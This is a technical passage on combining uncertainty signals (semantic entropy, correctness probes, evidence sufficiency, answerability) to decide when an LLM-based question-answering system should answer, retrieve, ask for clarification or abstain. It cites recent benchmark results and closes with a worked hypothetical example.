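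A rough calculation helps explain why confidence alone kept so few. The certification set had 41 unanswerable questions, of which a rule could accept at most two, or about 5%. If the scores follow normal curves, as in the earlier estimates, a confidence threshold that strict would keep about 31% of Llama's right answers. The limit on wrong answers by itself would allow a looser threshold that keeps about 67%. When a second score rejects the unanswerable questions, the confidence threshold can be looser.

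The limits are not very demanding. In 100 questions like Wagner's, Llama would get 21 right and 29 wrong, and 50 would have no answer. A system exactly at both limits, with a coverage of 0.75, would give about 16 right answers and 22 bad ones, so only 42% of its answers would be right. The error rates Wagner observed were well below the limits, and at those rates about 76% of answers would be right. But the two-threshold rule was never certified for a wrong-answer limit of 30% or less, partly because the certification sets contained only 18 to 23 wrong answers.

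With Llama, the learned score met both risk limits separately, with the same error counts as the two-threshold rule, although Wagner argues that a learned score can't certify the two risks separately. The learned score can't give the reason for declining a particular question, however, and a system needs that reason to point out a false premise.

### Semantic entropy and a correctness probe

A second signal can also help find ordinary wrong answers. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) combined semantic entropy with a probe that predicts, before the model answers, whether the answer will be right. They used logistic regression to weight the two. The table shows AUROCs for TriviaQA and for MedicalQA, a set of open-ended medical questions, with the best in each group in bold.

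| Model | TriviaQA: entropy | Probe | Both | MedicalQA: entropy | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | **0.88** | 0.81 | 0.86 | **0.69** | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.89 | **0.91** | 0.65 | 0.67 | **0.68** |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.75 | **0.79** | 0.70 | 0.76 | **0.79** |
| Ministral 8B | **0.82** | 0.75 | 0.80 | **0.77** | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Many of Qwen's answers had zero entropy, including a good number of wrong ones. Entropy can't rank these answers, but the probe gave them different scores, so the combination did better.

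Adding the probe to semantic entropy did not consistently help, although Phillips and colleagues report consistent gains over entropy-based signals. For Llama and Ministral, the combination was worse than entropy alone. Averaged over the four models, adding the probe raised AUROC by 0.013 on TriviaQA but lowered it by 0.017 on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, and by 0.011 on MedicalQA. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The gains over average token probability were much larger, from 0.65 to 0.81 on TriviaQA, but the probe alone scored 0.80.

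One possible reason for the drops is that Phillips and colleagues trained the probe and the combination on the same answers. A probe looks more accurate on its own training data than on new questions, so the regression may have given it too much weight. They consider this bias mild. A team can avoid it by training the combination on answers that weren't used to train the probe.

The combination can help even when it lowers AUROC. With Ministral on BioASQ, it reduced AUROC from 0.81 to 0.79 but let the system reach error rates below 15% at a useful coverage, which entropy alone did not. This can happen because AUROC counts every pair of correct and incorrect answers equally, while results at a strict threshold depend only on how well the signal ranks the most trusted answers.

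### Evidence and confidence

In a system with documents, the second signal can be about the documents. Joren and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the model's confidence in its answer and a yes-or-no label for whether the text was sufficient:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,(\text{confidence})+\beta_2\,(\text{sufficient})$$

The label is 1 or 0, so this score works like two thresholds on confidence. If $\beta_1$ is 4 and $\beta_2$ is 1, a system that requires a confidence of 0.85 when the text is insufficient will accept 0.60 when it is sufficient.

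Adding sufficiency to confidence raised the share of right answers among those given by up to 2% to 10%, depending on the model and dataset, compared with confidence alone. The gain was over 10% for a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, when the system answered only the questions it was rated most likely to get right. On MuSiQue, where the same model got only 18.4% right, the regression gave sufficiency a weight of zero. Joren and colleagues think this is because confidence alone predicted most of the errors there.

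This rule fits the quiz app. It doesn't fit the legal tool, because an answer with high enough confidence can still pass without evidence.

### When more signals help

Adding signals helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose *k* signals each have an AUROC of 0.80 and follow normal curves, and any two have a correlation of ρ within the right answers and within the wrong ones. Averaging them gives

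$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.80)\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}\right)$$

Two signals with no correlation reach 0.88, while six with a correlation of 0.9 reach only 0.81.

Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, found a similar pattern in real signals. They trained classifiers to combine many signals (17 for short answers) on nine datasets of mathematics, factual questions, reading comprehension, code and long texts. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now old. The best combination had a higher AUROC than the best single signal in 30 of 32 tests, by up to 0.07. Simpler methods, such as logistic regression, achieved most of the benefit with 100 to 200 labelled answers.

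Combinations of signals that compare sampled answers or ask the model to judge itself, without using token probabilities, beat the best single signal of that kind in 19 of 20 tests. Combinations of six signals from the token probabilities of one answer beat the best single signal of their kind in only 11 of 20. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that this is because the six signals are too similar.

They also trained the combinations on one dataset and tested them on a related one, such as another set of mathematics problems. The combination still beat the best single signal in 23 of 28 tests, tied in two and lost in three, and its AUROC was at most 0.03 lower than when it was trained on the target dataset. They did not test transfer from mathematics to factual questions, or from one model to another. These results are AUROCs, so they don't show whether a threshold chosen on one dataset would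 work on another.

### A fallback for unfamiliar inputs

Stacey and colleagues designed a rule for larger changes of task, which they call hybrid back-off. It combines a probe with the plain probability of the answer, and gives the probe less weight as the input gets further from the training data. If *R* is the share of training examples that are closer to the centre of that data than the new input, by Mahalanobis distance, the weight on the answer's probability is

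$$W=\min(R+0.5,\;1)$$

The probe gets the remaining weight, 1 − *W*. When *R* is 0.2, the answer's probability gets a weight of 0.7 and the probe gets 0.3. Once *R* passes 0.5, the probe gets no weight, even though half of the training examples are also that far out.

On short answers from Llama, the rule's prediction-rejection ratio was 0.66 when the probe was trained and tested on the same dataset, compared with 0.63 for the probe alone and 0.57 for the answer's probability. When the probe was trained on summaries or on medical questions instead, the rule scored 0.57, the same as the answer's probability. This was much better than an older hybrid trained only on the medical questions, which scored −0.14, although that hybrid scored 0.59 after training on nine other datasets.

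A fallback can't be better than the signal it falls back on, and on longer texts the answer's probability was no better than chance. There, the rule cut the probe's ratio on its own dataset from 0.32 to 0.20. Stacey and colleagues also converted both signals to ranks within the whole test set, which a live service can't do because questions arrive one at a time. A service could instead rank each new answer against a stored set of earlier ones, but it would have to test this version separately.

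### A learned combination is also a signal

One objection to all of these learned rules is that they have the problem they are meant to solve. A combination is an uncertainty signal too, and its weights reflect which signals worked on the source task. If agreement between samples was reliable on trivia, the combination will still give agreement a high weight when a misleading document makes every sample repeat the same mistake.

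The results support this objection for large changes of task but not for small ones. Chauhan and colleagues' combinations transferred well between similar datasets, but the older hybrid that Stacey and colleagues tested did worse on an unfamiliar dataset than rejecting answers at random. A learned combination can also do worse than a simple signal without any obvious change of task. When Salem and colleagues tested Qwen3 4B on science questions, it answered 77% of them using a learned combination and 85% using the model's probability for its chosen option. The two methods exceeded the error limit about equally often.

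Separate thresholds have a similar problem. Wagner's answerability score was almost perfect on SelfAware but much weaker on real questions with false premises, and a threshold can't correct that. But separate thresholds let a team test each signal on the target task and see which one has failed, whereas poor results from a learned score don't show which part is responsible.

If the team can label 100 to 200 answers from the target task, it can retrain the weights on them, which largely answers the objection. It will need separate labels to certify the threshold. A sample of that size may also contain few ambiguous questions or false premises, so the new weights may reflect only the common kinds of error.

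### Matching the response to the cause

Even a score that predicted every error perfectly wouldn't show what to do next. One option is to let the model decide. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a benchmark called ConfuseBench. Each of its 650 cases is hard for one of three reasons, and each reason calls for a different response. The model should retrieve a document if one is missing, ask the user if the question is ambiguous, and reason step by step if the problem is too difficult for it.

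GPT-4o identified the cause in 49% of cases, and the best model, Qwen2.5 72B, in 55%. Llama 3 70B scored 41%, only three points more than a system that always chose ambiguity would have scored. GPT-4o recognised 76% of ambiguous questions but only 19% of cases with a missing document. In one example, a user wants a yoga class in New York, but the system retrieves a page about London. The model may then ask whether the user meant London, when it should search again.

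In ordinary use, models seem to make the opposite mistake and rarely ask for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise ambiguity when asked about it, but answered directly in 80% to 95% of responses. The difference probably comes from the prompt, since ConfuseBench makes the model choose between causes of uncertainty. Neither result supports leaving the decision to the model alone.

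Showing a model its own uncertainty helps somewhat. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each AmbigQA question and put them in a second prompt that told the model to clarify, abstain or answer. A simulated user with one reading of the question in mind replied to any clarifying question. With Qwen3 14B, accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 40% to between 59% and 64%, mostly because it abstained more. The same instructions without the samples gave 43%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the instructions alone raised accuracy from 59% to 67%, and the samples added at most about two more points. Baan and colleagues found that choosing between clarifying and abstaining remained hard.

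This is partly because different causes can have the same effect on a signal. Two papers from 2026 have several models answer the same question and measure how much they disagree. *CLAIM* treats disagreement as a sign that the question is ambiguous and uses it to decide when to ask the user. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* treats it as a sign that one model is confidently wrong. Both can be right. Models may disagree about Clay Matthews because they picked different men with that name or because one has the wrong figure. A system that uses disagreement to choose a response needs another signal to tell these cases apart, such as the number of plausible readings of the question.

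The timing of a signal can matter as much as what it measures. A confidence score at the end of an answer can help a system decide whether to show it, but a warning during the reasoning leaves time to retrieve a document. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to write a marker when its reasoning seemed unreliable, and used a probe at that point to decide whether to retrieve. The system sent 88% of the wrong answers to retrieval, compared with 15% before training, and 83% of the answers it sent were wrong. That 83% is only a modest improvement over sending every answer to retrieval, in which case roughly 71% would have been wrong, because the trained model averaged only 29% accuracy across six datasets.

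### Four questions to one service

A hypothetical reference service must support every answer with a document. It measures its confidence in the answer, whether the documents support the answer, whether the question has a single interpretation, and whether the question has an answer. The scores below are invented, and higher is always better. The service requires at least 0.80 for confidence and 0.50 for each of the others, based on labelled questions from its own users.

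| Question | Confidence | Support | Single reading | Answerable | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is Manchester United's stadium called? | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 | Answer |
| Who won the men's football World Cup in 2010? | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.95 | Retrieve |
| How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career? | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.93 | Ask |
| Why did Einstein fail mathematics at school? | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.20 | Abstain |

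If the service used confidence alone, it would answer all four questions. The four readings average 0.95 for the stadium question and 0.73 for each of the others. The service could use a threshold on the average to decline those three, but it would then treat them all the same way.

The service answers "Old Trafford" and cites the document. For the World Cup question, the model answers "Spain", but the retrieved article is about the 2014 tournament, so the service searches again. If it finds an article about the 2010 final, support rises to 0.96 and it can answer. If the second search also fails, it abstains.

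The Einstein question has high support because the service found an article that repeats the myth. The service declines to explain why Einstein failed mathematics and looks for a source about the premise. If a biography shows that he did well in mathematics, the service can cite it. It shouldn't correct the premise from memory, since only about half of Llama's challenges in Wagner's test matched the reference corrections. Real answerability scores are also much less reliable on false premises than the 0.20 here suggests, so some users will get a direct answer to a question like this.

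The page retrieved for Clay Matthews gives the son's 91.5 sacks. The service asks which man the user means, and the user says the father. The service must then measure support again for the new question, because the first page doesn't cover the father's career. Support falls to 0.04, so the service searches for a page about the father before it answers.
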